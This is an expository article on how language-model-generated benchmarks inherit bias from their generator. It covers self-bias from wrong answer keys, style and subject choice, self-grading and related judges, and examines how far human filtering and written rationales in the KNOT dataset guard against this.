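# Human filtering and written rationales as safeguards against bias in benchmarks generated by a language model

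## Model-written benchmarks and the human checks on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. An item is one question with its answer and any accompanying text, and the answer key is the set of answers that count as correct. In the simplest case, every model gets the same items, a program compares each reply with the key, and the score is the share of replies that match. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, works this way. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate GSM8K into the ability that people want to know about (reasoning in several steps), the task that stands in for it (word problems with short answers) and the metric (an exact match with the key). Nobody can observe the ability directly, so the benchmark's usefulness depends heavily on how well the task represents it. A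 benchmark is valid if its scores measure the intended ability. To be valid, a single item only has to meet its specification and have the right answer in the key.

People used to write nearly all benchmark items, but language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text on request, now write a good part of them. The model that writes a benchmark's items is called its generator. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 31.2% contained material from a language model and 43.3% contained new items that the researchers had written by hand, with considerable overlap between the two groups. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes automation further with BenchHarness, a system of cooperating AI agents. A user describes what to test, for instance whether a model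 can follow one speaker among overlapping voices. The agents then look for suitable datasets, plan and write the items, fill in the reference answers and review the result, and people check the finished benchmark.

The obvious reason to have a language model write a benchmark is cost. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one item from its system costs about half a US cent and takes about 0.4 minutes when a small model, GPT-4o mini, writes it. At that rate, 500 items cost about $2.50 and take a little over three hours.

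Benchmarks can also become saturated as they age, meaning that the best models score so close together, and so near the highest score anyone has reached, that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the top five models are level and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which means that the gap was at most about 0.6 of its standard error. New items can separate the top models again, but it is less clear that model-written items keep them separated for longer. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample had low saturation but were also young, while expert-curated benchmarks had comparatively low saturation for their age.

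Some subjects change too fast for a team of human writers to keep up. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, automate the whole process for questions about the daily news. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, point out that people find it harder to write sufficiently difficult questions as models match or pass human ability.

Generator bias is any regularity in style, subjects, reasoning or answers that a set of items takes from the model that generated it. For example, the model may repeat the same sentence structures or subjects, or introduce its own errors into the answer key. One possible consequence is self-bias, the extra score or rank that a model gains on a benchmark it generated. Dataset builders commonly respond by involving people in the process.

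### One item from source to release

Suppose a benchmark builder wants to know whether models can combine two facts from a short text. The item that follows is invented, but most of the steps for making it come from *Untangle the KNOT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which describes how they built KNOT, a dataset of questions about passages that contradict what a model learned earlier.

The builder begins with a knowledge base (a large table of facts, such as the public database Wikidata) and a rule for selecting facts from it. For example, the rule might select the facts that Ilse Brandt works at the Varga Institute and that the Varga Institute is in Szeged. The choice of table and rule determines what the item is about before the generator is used.

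The generator now receives both facts with an instruction to turn them into a passage of about a hundred words. It chooses the order, tone and filler. For example, it might add details that were not in the table, such as that Brandt studies river plants, joined the institute after some years abroad, and spends her summers at its field station in Tokaj.

The builder supplies a template question, "In which city is the employer of this person?", and the generator rewords it to sound natural, as in "In which city does Ilse Brandt work?" The answer key, "Szeged", comes from the table. The builder adds other accepted names for the city, such as the German "Szegedin", so that the scoring program does not mark a correct reply wrong.

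The next step is human filtering, in which annotators, people who judge or label data, accept or discard generated items using criteria the builder has stated. Liu and colleagues asked whether the passage contained the required fact and whether the question was faithful to its template. Brandt's item meets the first criterion. It should fail the second, because the template asked where her employer is and the new wording asks where she works, which is Tokaj for part of the year. A careful annotator would discard the item, but one in a hurry might miss the difference. Suppose the generator then produces another version, without the field station, and an annotator accepts it.

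A person then answers the question and writes a rationale, also called a chain of thought, which gives the steps from question to answer. In this example, the rationale might be that the passage places Brandt at the Varga Institute and the institute is in Szeged, so she works in Szeged. To write it, the annotator has to find steps in the text that lead to the answer. If there are none, the annotator can reject the item, as Liu and colleagues allowed theirs to do.

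To check whether such judgements depend on who makes them, the builder has a second person judge the same items independently. Annotator agreement is how often the two give the same judgement, and builders often report it as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The builder again decides how to handle disputed items. In *RAGCap-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search for documents before answering, three specialists answered each question, the majority answer became the answer key, and discussion settled the cases without a majority.

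Finally, the builder chooses which items to release, sets the scoring rule, and decides whether to publish the answer key or keep it private. The annotators can only reject an item or explain its answer, and do not choose its subject or wording.

Real projects depart from this route, and "human-checked" can mean quite different amounts of checking. For *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in AI search, people inspected a sample of the items that automatic filters had accepted, mainly to estimate how many defects were left. They discarded the bad items they found, but nobody checked the items outside the sample. For *RAGCap-Bench*, several models first answered every multiple-choice question, and the builders dropped those on which all the models chose the same option. This removed roughly 70 to 85% of the generated questions before the expert annotators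 saw any. Xiong and colleagues had two reviewers judge 50 of the 200 items in each benchmark for evidence and fit to the task. The reviewers verified the reference answers to all 200, but with help from GPT-6.1-Sol, the model that had built the benchmark, so this check was not independent of the generator.

### Training data and test data

Brandt's item could end up in test data, which researchers use to score a model, or in training data. A model learns from training data as its developers adjust it to bring its output closer to the examples. Many datasets contain both kinds, and a human check on one does not protect the other.

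KNOT, for example, includes human-written answers and rationales in its training set. A model that learns from them may reason more as the annotators did, but the rationales do not change the wording or choice of subjects in the test questions used to score it. Similarly, a flawless test set cannot correct bad training examples, though it may reveal their effects on the model.

Test data arguably need a stricter check than training data. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan and colleagues observe that one can judge synthetic training data by training a model on them and measuring its performance. A benchmark has no such later stage, and people read its scores directly, so readers can mistake an error in the benchmark for a fact about the models.

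The two kinds of data can also contaminate each other. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data. If one generator writes both the training and test sets, they may share a format even if they have no questions in common.

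### Who writes, who answers and who grades

The phrase "model-generated benchmark" covers three arrangements, and people easily confuse them because the questions can look identical.

In the first, the model supplies only the wording. KNOT is one example, since its answers come from the knowledge base. *RAGCap-Bench* is another, since the generator writes the questions and options but the experts determine which options are right. Clumsy wording can still spoil such an item, as the field station did, but the model does not determine the correct answer.

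In the second, the model also supplies the answers. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* has the model produce a question, a rationale and an answer together, then check each step and solve the question again several times. If the most common new answer conflicts with the original, the model compares the two lines of reasoning and chooses one. Because the model wrote the rationale itself, the rationale doesn't show whether a person could follow the same reasoning.

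*SILENCER* distinguishes the first two arrangements with the notation R(M | Q, L), which is the performance of model M on a benchmark whose questions come from Q and whose answers (labels) come from L. In the first arrangement, Q is a model and L is a person or a database. In the second, one model supplies both the questions and the labels. When that model is also M, the answer key may contain its own mistakes, and it gets a point each time it repeats one.

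In the third arrangement, a model also grades the replies. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind, built at Anthropic to measure how often a model shows an unwanted behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. A researcher describes the behaviour. One agent invents scenarios that might bring it out, another plays the user and any software tools in the conversation, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 without an answer key. People can look over sample scenarios, but the judge needs a separate check because filtering scenarios doesn't show whether its scores are accurate. Gupta and colleagues compared their judge's scores with their own labels on 40 transcripts.

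In Zheng, Luo and colleagues' *BenchBench* (2026), models write both the questions and the reference answers. A program grades the replies it can match exactly, numerically or symbolically, and a judge model grades the rest, about 22% of the counted replies.

### Faulty items and biased sets

A faulty item has a defect that doesn't depend on other items. Its passage may lack the fact needed to answer the question, the question may have two defensible answers, or the answer key may be wrong. In principle, anyone with the item, the source and enough knowledge of the subject can find the fault without looking at any other item.

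A benchmark can be biased even if every item in it is sound. Suppose a generator chooses the people in its passages, and 180 of 200 items are about scientists. Every passage contains the facts it should, and every answer key is correct. Model A answers 90% of the scientist items correctly and 60% of the others, while Model B answers 80% of each. A scores 87% overall and B scores 80%. If only half the items were about scientists, A would score 75% and B would still score 80%, so B would rank first.

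Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's items as a small sample of all the items that could test the same ability. Human writers also produce unrepresentative samples. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. Good results on it do not predict results with larger numbers. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If half of the questions in that population are about scientists, Model A's benchmark accuracy is 87% and its generalized accuracy is 75%. The error margins on generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for chance in which questions were included, but they do not account for a consistent preference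 for scientists.

The two filter criteria above give an annotator no reason to reject a sound item for being the 180th about a scientist. Even an annotator who kept count could only remove items. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), which concerns training data on German law, describes its reviewer as "strictly subtractive", meaning it can discard candidates but cannot add new types of question. That reviewer is a model, but a person who can only accept or discard items has the same limit. Balancing the 200 items would mean discarding 160 good ones, and it could not add an item about a shopkeeper if the generator had never written one.

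The two problems overlap. A wrong answer key is a fault in one item, but if the generator tends to repeat the error when tested, many wrong keys bias the whole benchmark in its favour. Correcting the keys would help with both problems.

Liu and colleagues said their human checks were meant to catch badly generated items and to reduce bias towards the model that wrote the questions. Such bias is at least partly a property of the whole set rather than of individual items, so it is far from obvious that the same filter and rationales can serve both aims.

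## How the generating model biases its own benchmark

A model can score higher on a benchmark it wrote for at least four reasons. The questions may use wording it processes easily, cover subjects it handles well, or leave out problems it cannot solve, and the answer key may contain wrong answers that the model repeats when tested and gets credit for. The wrong answers seem to matter most, at least when the model writes the key as well as the questions.

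### Familiar wording

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It therefore assigns high probability to questions written in its own style, and it may misread them less often than the same questions in unfamiliar phrasing.

This can only happen if models have distinct styles, and they do. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier trained on 10,000 texts from each of five chat models identified the source of 97.1% of new texts, where guessing would give 20%. According to the summary in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), accuracy was still 88.9% when the words were shuffled and 73.1% when the classifier saw only formatting marks such as headings and bullets. Much of what distinguishes the models must therefore be vocabulary and layout.

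A model's signature also survives rewriting. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, with a simple statistical classifier that named the right model for 81% of unedited replies. They then had a language model paraphrase every reply in full, and stripped out formatting, capital letters, punctuation and the opening and closing words. Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Light human editing of a generated question probably leaves much of the signature in place too, although they did not test that.

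The strength of the signature depends heavily on the task. On unedited text, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right for 95% of arguments and advice and 88% of creative writing, but for only 36% of rewritten passages and 39% of texts that combined given sources. A generator that turns two facts from a database into a passage, as in the Ilse Brandt example, has less freedom than one that invents a scenario, so it should leave a weaker signature.

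A recognisable style doesn't necessarily make a benchmark unfair, though. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of questions about patients' medical records, tested this fairly directly. Its answers come from a fixed structured record of each patient, and Kimi 2.5 Thinking only wrote the record up as clinical text. For 100 patients, a GPT model wrote the text again from the same record, and four models were scored on both versions. The ranking hardly changed, and the score changes did not suggest that models related to either generator had an advantage. The scores of two models unrelated to either generator moved by 0.028 and 0.037 on average, so a smaller advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

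A generator's style can also distort a benchmark without favoring the generator itself. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can tell a test from real use by asking them to judge transcripts. Every model tested rated transcripts from Claude as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini. The identity of the generator explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings, when it should have explained none, and the mix of generators could change how models ranked. A check for self-bias alone would miss this kind of generator bias.

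### Convenient subjects and missing problems

A model that picks the subjects for a benchmark will tend to pick those its training covered well. Builders often try to prevent this by drawing subjects at random. In the method from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, for example, the model first lists attributes of a question, such as its topic, with several possible values for each. A program then draws a random combination, and the model writes a question to match. The draw spreads questions evenly over the list, but the model wrote the list, so a topic it left out never gets a question.

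A generator may also choose easy cases within a subject. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, and Aymara, a language of the Andes. In one version of the task, the model also had to write an English translation of its text to serve as the reference. An automatic metric scored translations of the texts, with lower scores meaning fewer problems. In all six comparisons, scores were better when the model also had to write the reference. For Bemba, the score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 for Gemini, from 5.33 to 4.76 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.07 to 3.89 for Claude.

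Xu and colleagues conclude that a model that must also supply the reference translation avoids writing texts it cannot translate well. The effect is small for Claude and large for Gemini, but Gemini's result may also have another cause. When Gemini wrote texts without references, 22.3% of them degenerated into repeating the same phrase, which would hurt any translation.

Leaving out hard problems makes a benchmark easier, and *SHELF* (2026) cites work by Gill and colleagues in which model-written reading questions were easier than the human-written originals. But an easier benchmark does not by itself create self-bias. If every model finds the missing problems equally hard, all the scores rise together. The generator gains an advantage over other models only if it leaves out problems that they could have solved.

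Selection can also bias a benchmark against the model that generated it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a puzzle, such as a paragraph with one sentence that does not belong, a second agent checks it and a third tries to solve it. If the solver succeeds, the writer makes the puzzle harder. A puzzle normally enters the benchmark once the solver fails. In most of the paper's experiments, the same model served as all three agents, so the process favoured puzzles that this model got wrong.

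Their results before and after this step fit that interpretation. On the easy first versions, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B each scored highest of twelve models on the set it had generated, LLaMA by about three points. On the final versions, none of the four generators came first on its own set, and LLaMA dropped to fourth on its set, six points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Yoa and colleagues also report an index of family advantage that is close to zero for all four generators, between −0.57 and 2.00 points. This index is hard to rely on because it does not follow from their own results. On the set that GPT-4o generated, the four GPT models averaged 70.2% and the other eight models 56.3%, a gap of nearly 14 points, but the reported index is −0.53. The gap is not good evidence of bias either, because two models with very low scores on every set lower the other models' average. The movement of individual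 models between the first and final versions is more informative.

### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose a model writes 100 benchmark questions and gets 12 of the answers in the key wrong. The model and a rival each answer 80 of the other 88 questions correctly. On the 12 questions with wrong keys, the generating model repeats its wrong answer nine times and answers correctly three times. The rival gives the same wrong answer as the key twice and the correct answer eight times. Graded against the key, the generating model scores 89 and the rival 82, but they actually answered 83 and 88 questions correctly.

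An error rate of 12% is realistic for the models of early 2025. In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the answer keys that seven models wrote for their own mathematics questions. On average, 87.7% of the answers were correct, from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B.

They also prove that models do better, on average, against their own keys. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to some question. If the model writes the key and later answers the question independently, its two answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², summed over the possible answers. Call the average of this over T models E₁. If model j writes the key instead, the answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y), and the average over all pairs of models, including each model with itself, is E₂. The difference is

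E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so E₁ is at least as large as E₂, and the two are equal only when all the models have the same answer probabilities. For example, suppose one model answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, while another answers A 20% of the time and B 80%. The first matches its own answer key 82% of the time and the second matches its own 68% of the time, but each matches the other's key only 26% of the time.

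The proof covers the average, so a model can still do worse on its own key than on another model's. A model that guesses at random gains almost nothing from having written the key. The proof also doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the matches include right answers as well as repeated mistakes. The formula suggests why related models might share the advantage, since models that tend to give similar answers will match each other's keys more often.

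### Measuring self-bias against a human-written benchmark

A model's raw score on its own benchmark reveals little, because the benchmark may just be easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. They do this once for the model's own benchmark and once for a human-written one. Self-bias is the first ratio minus the second:

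B(M) = R(M | M, M) / average R of the reference models on the same items − R(M | human, human) / average R of the reference models on the human items

R(M | Q, L) is again the score of model M on questions from Q with labels from L. Suppose a model scores 72% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, and 55% on the human benchmark, where the reference models average 50%. The ratios are 1.20 and 1.10, so its self-bias is 1.20 − 1.10 = 0.10.

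The seven generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each also took every test and served as a reference model. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. When the reference models average 60%, these values correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

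In later runs with up to 16 reference models, the averages were 0.121 in mathematics, 0.080 in language understanding and 0.110 in commonsense reasoning. The effect also appeared with a simpler way of generating the questions, where the averages were 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109.

To find the source of the gain, Yuan and colleagues had the model generate one part of the benchmark at a time and measured how much higher its relative score was than on the ordinary human benchmark.

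| Part from the model | Rest of the benchmark | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style: the model paraphrases the questions | Human questions and human key | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Subject choice: the model decides what to ask | o3-mini rewords the questions and writes the key | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Labels: the model writes the key | Human questions in their original wording | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |

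The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts, which is larger than the overall bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 against 0.058 in language understanding). As a share of the overall bias, wrong labels alone would account for 89% in mathematics and 95% in language understanding. The sum may be too large partly because the label measure uses human-written questions. A model that avoids problems it cannot solve will make fewer mistakes in the answer key to its own questions than in a key to human-written ones, so the measure may overstate how much wrong labels contribute in practice. The order of the three parts is probably more reliable than their shares.

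Avoidance would show up under subject choice rather than in its own row, since subject choice covers anything about the selection of questions that suits the model.

That row also depends on o3-mini doing work that the definition assigns to people, which is to reword the model's questions and answer them. Having people do this for every model and task would have taken too much labour. o3-mini's rewording replaces one model's style with another's, and its answer key contains its own mistakes. Two of the seven generators are also OpenAI models and may make some of the same mistakes. These problems make the subject-choice figures the least reliable of the three.

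Both human benchmarks are public, and some of the models seem to have been trained on the questions, which raises their scores on the human benchmarks and lowers their measured self-bias. A statistical test flagged QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model in mathematics, and those two plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding. The remaining models then look worse than they should on the human benchmarks, so their measured self-bias is too high.

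Contamination of the human benchmark matters for any single model's figure but not for the averages of 0.103 and 0.058, because the seven models were their own reference group. Their relative scores on that benchmark must average exactly 1 whether or not some of them had seen it, so the errors cancel. Contamination may still affect the label measure, since a model that has memorized the human questions will make fewer mistakes in labelling them.

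### When the generator also grades

Yuan and colleagues studied tasks with definite answers. A translation has no single right answer, so a model that writes a translation benchmark often also grades the translations. Xu and colleagues measured how much bias the writing and the grading each add. Three models wrote 200 texts for each language direction, from instructions that varied the topic, length and style. All three models then translated every text.

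Their definition of self-bias uses ranks because scores from different graders are on different scales. Self-bias is the average rank a model gets on its own benchmark minus the average rank it gets on the other models' benchmarks. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own benchmark than on the others. For translation from Bemba into English, Claude's average rank was 1.17 on its own benchmark, 1.64 on Gemini's and 1.93 on GPT-4.1's. The last two average about 1.79, so Claude's self-bias is about −0.62.

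The next table has the averages for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish.

| Source of the texts and grades | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own texts, independent metric | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model's own texts, model's own grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Human texts, model's own grades | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Each model did better on its own texts even when an independent metric did the grading. Self-grading made this bias significantly larger for all three models. Claude's grew nearly sixfold, while GPT-4.1's grew by less than a quarter. Every model ranked first when it both generated the texts and did the grading.

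The two sources of bias don't simply add together. GPT-4.1 favoured itself more when grading translations of human texts than when it had also written the texts. Xu and colleagues caution against comparing the result for human texts directly with the others because the texts differ, but it still shows that using human-written texts doesn't make a self-grading model fair.

### Why the language of the items mattered

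The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba, the figures with self-grading were −0.15 for Gemini, 0.10 for GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for Claude. From Bemba into English, they were −0.59, −0.20 and −0.62.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to fluency. In English, all three models can follow an instruction to vary their texts, and their vocabularies are about equally varied. In a language with little training data, each model reuses its own small set of phrases. Gemini's Bemba texts, for example, resembled each other more than they resembled those of GPT-4.1 or Claude, even when the topics were unrelated. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, which supports this account.

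The broken texts show how such habits might help the model that wrote them. When translating its own repetitive Bemba texts into English, Gemini kept the repetition in 81% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude on the same texts. Gemini was somewhat better than the other two at recovering the intended meaning. GPT-4.1 produced too few broken texts to show whether it has the same advantage with its own.

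Models have their own style in English too, since the classifiers described earlier identify the author of English text with very high accuracy. But the quirks of that style probably give the author little advantage, because other capable models can read the text just as well. In Bemba, the quirks may make a text hard for everyone but its author.

To test whether the pattern holds outside translation, Xu and colleagues also had the models write open-ended prompts for a chatbot and grade the replies. With English prompts, self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude. With Bemba prompts, it was −0.385 for Gemini and −0.180 for Claude. But GPT-4.1's self-bias was nearly the same in both languages, at −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba. Fluency therefore can't fully explain self-bias, and a benchmark written only in English may still be biased.

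A low figure can also mean that the scores left little room for bias. In Chinese-to-English translation, the models scored nearly all the translations close to the maximum of 6. Each model still gave its own translations the highest average score, but by tiny margins.

### What the other models' rankings can stand in for

*SILENCER* compares each model with a human-written benchmark, while Xu and colleagues compare it with its two peers' rankings. For languages such as Bemba or Aymara, peer rankings are often one of the few options, because people who can write and grade a benchmark are hard to find. These rankings can show whether a model rates itself higher than others rate it, but not which rating is right. A model that really is the best will look biased if its peers rank it lower. A preference that all three models share, such as one for smooth but inaccurate translations, will not show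 up.

A model's self-bias looks larger than it is when its peers also favour themselves. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first and place the other two second and third equally often. Each model gets rank 1 from itself and an average of 2.5 from its peers, so its measured self-bias is −1.5. But its fair rank is 2, so it overrates itself by only one place. The other half place comes from its peers ranking themselves first, which lowers the average rank they give it.

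The measurements with the independent metric are more reliable because the peers contribute texts but no grades. The bias was smaller in these measurements but still present, so the peers' grading cannot explain all of it.

### Judges related to the generator

A judge model can favour a model that had no part in writing the benchmark. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. Such training is common, since developers often use a strong model's replies to train a smaller one.

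GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small "student" model was trained on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two existing sets of questions. For each pair of judges, the preference leakage score takes the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, then averages the two percentages. If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 38%, the average win rate is 50% and the score is 24%.

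The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with the larger Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and LLaMA it was close to zero with either student, so the effect does not appear for every pair of models.

The bias also weakened when the judge and the source of the training data were less closely related. In further tests with the first pair, the score was 19 to 22% when the training data came from a model that had learned from the judge. It was 8.9% when the judge and the source were closely related models from one company, and 2.8% when they were more distantly related.

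The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' replies, although a trained classifier told three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is therefore a poor test for this bias. Style seems to account for part of the bias, since the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies to remove stylistic habits.

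Checking the items cannot remove this bias, since it affects how the replies are scored, though it doesn't always change the models' ranking. In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, GPT-5.6-Sol was both a judge and a contestant. Its scores somewhat favoured the GPT family compared with human ratings, but leaving out its scores for GPT models did not change the ranking.

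### Results with newer models

The generators in *SILENCER* and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the papers' exact figures should not be applied to newer models. Stronger models may write fewer wrong answers, which would shrink the largest source of self-bias, unless builders have them write harder questions.

Self-bias has not disappeared, though. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, used GPT-5.5 to write the conversations. It then repeated the process with Claude Opus 4.7, keeping the source documents, instructions and quality checks the same, and ranked 21 judges on both versions. The bias affected whichever model had written the conversations, while the other judges' ranks barely moved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither version, came first on both. If this is typical, a generated benchmark may rank other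 models fairly well but misplace its own generator.

Some papers report, on weaker evidence, that the generating model has no advantage. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicting social roles, was originally generated with GPT-4.1. A second version was generated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper takes Gemini's top score on both as confirmation that the benchmark is objective. But a model can lead on both versions and still gain an advantage on the one it generated. The relevant test is whether the gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 changed with the generator.

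A low rank doesn't rule out bias towards the generator either. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated part of *EpiQAL* (2026), an epidemiology benchmark, and came ninth of 15 models on that part, but it might have come twelfth on a human-written benchmark. *EpiQAL* also points out that rank alone does not test for bias.

Newer benchmarks also tend to leave the generator less to decide, which makes it more plausible that any bias is small. In *SOMA* (2026), on understanding body movements in video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, and both the right and wrong answers come from existing annotations. In *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a shared template led two models to write questions with similar numbers of correct options. From the same 100 texts, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 44 multiple-answer questions with two correct options and 56 with three, while Qwen-Plus had written 45 with two, 54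 with three and one with four.

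## The human checks in the KNOT dataset

In 2024, Liu and colleagues published KNOT, a set of questions about passages that contradict a model's training. The models involved are now several generations old, but KNOT is still a useful case because its human checks had a stated purpose. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their generator, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, could introduce bias, and hired annotators to "resolve" it. But KNOT's protection against the most serious kind of self-bias comes mainly from a database and only partly from those annotators.

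### From a Wikidata fact to a question

Wikidata stores a fact as two entities, such as people or places, joined by a relation. Liu and colleagues altered such facts by swapping one entity for another. In their published example, the altered fact puts Niaqornat, a small settlement in Greenland, in the London Borough of Waltham Forest. The generator wrote a passage from the altered fact and others about the borough. Its instructions were to write like a journalist, use about 200 words, include every fact, and avoid words such as "surprising" that would hint that something was false.

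The questions have three levels of difficulty. The answer to a direct extraction question is in the passage, as in "In which borough is Niaqornat?" An explicit reasoning question includes the reasoning steps, as in "Which country does the borough containing Niaqornat belong to?" An implicit reasoning question requires the reader to work out the steps, as in "In which country is Niaqornat located?" Only the last example comes from KNOT. The other two were invented for comparison.

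Each question starts as a prototype, a database query with a gap, such as "Niaqornat, country, ?". The generator had instructions to write several natural versions of each query. For the direct and implicit questions, it also received the answer as a hint and had to keep it out of the question. The answer came from Wikidata, so the generator did not choose it.

This prevents most of the bias that could come from wrong labels, the largest source of self-bias in *SILENCER*. It also greatly reduces the generator's influence over the choice of subjects. Wikidata has gaps, and Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *KoRC*, an earlier benchmark from largely the same group, that it holds more information in English. But the generator did not create those gaps, and there is no obvious reason why they would favour it. The generator still controls the wording, including any details it adds to the passage.

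### What the filter covered

Annotators checked whether each passage contained the altered fact and whether each question was faithful to its prototype. They discarded 8.0% of the items.

These criteria suit the design well. The answer exists before the text does, so an item goes wrong mainly when the text doesn't match the answer, and the criteria cover the two places where that is most likely. The appendix of the KNOT paper has an example. The query is about which country a place called Paradise is in, but one of the five generated questions is "Is Paradise located in a province or a territory of Canada?" This question is about the type of region instead of the country, and it also reveals the country. An annotator who compared it with the prototype should discard it.

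The rest of the passage gets much less attention. The Waltham Forest passage calls the borough an "administrative territorial entity", which is Wikidata's jargon, although the instructions prohibited the word "entity". It uses "culture" four times and "vibrant" twice. It also calls Niaqornat a "remote hamlet", which fits the real settlement but is odd for a place in London. The generator may have added that detail from memory. None of this is grounds for rejection under the two criteria, and the passage did reach the annotator who wrote its rationale.

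An annotator can also apply both criteria without answering the question. If the passage said that Niaqornat was in Waltham Forest and, two sentences later, that its residents fish off the coast of Greenland, the item would still pass, because the passage would contain the altered fact and the question would match its prototype. Someone who had to answer the question would be more likely to notice the conflict.

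### The Niaqornat rationale

For part of the dataset, people did have to answer. They wrote out the reasoning as well, and they could reject a question that they found unanswerable. The published rationale for the Niaqornat question has three steps:

1. Niaqornat is in the London Borough of Waltham Forest. The annotator takes this from the passage, and it is the altered fact.
2. Waltham Forest is in the United Kingdom. The annotator introduces this with "we all know", so it comes from memory. The passage mentions Greater London but never names the country.
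3. Niaqornat is therefore in the United Kingdom. This follows from the first two steps, although it is false in the real world.

Here a model must ignore its stored knowledge about Niaqornat but still use its stored knowledge about London. It will answer Greenland or Denmark if it relies on stored knowledge for everything, but it needs some of that knowledge to work out which country the borough is in.

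Writing out the steps confirms that a person can answer the question from the passage with ordinary knowledge, and would expose a missing fact. But the rationale uses only one clause of a passage of about 210 words, and it would be just as valid if the generator had written the rest in a completely different style.

Liu and colleagues supplied 20 templates for phrasing the rationales. They also plotted the opening words of the rationales and concluded that the annotators' writing was diverse. Some of that variety presumably comes from the templates, so the plot is weak evidence that the annotators reasoned in different ways.

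### Rationales for training, filtering for the test

The human-written rationales went into the training set, which has 603 direct, 190 explicit and 26 implicit questions. The test set has 5,533 questions, and people only filtered those. By level, there are 3,887 direct, 1,136 explicit and 510 implicit questions. (An appendix gives the first two sizes the other way round, but the published percentages are only possible with this order.)

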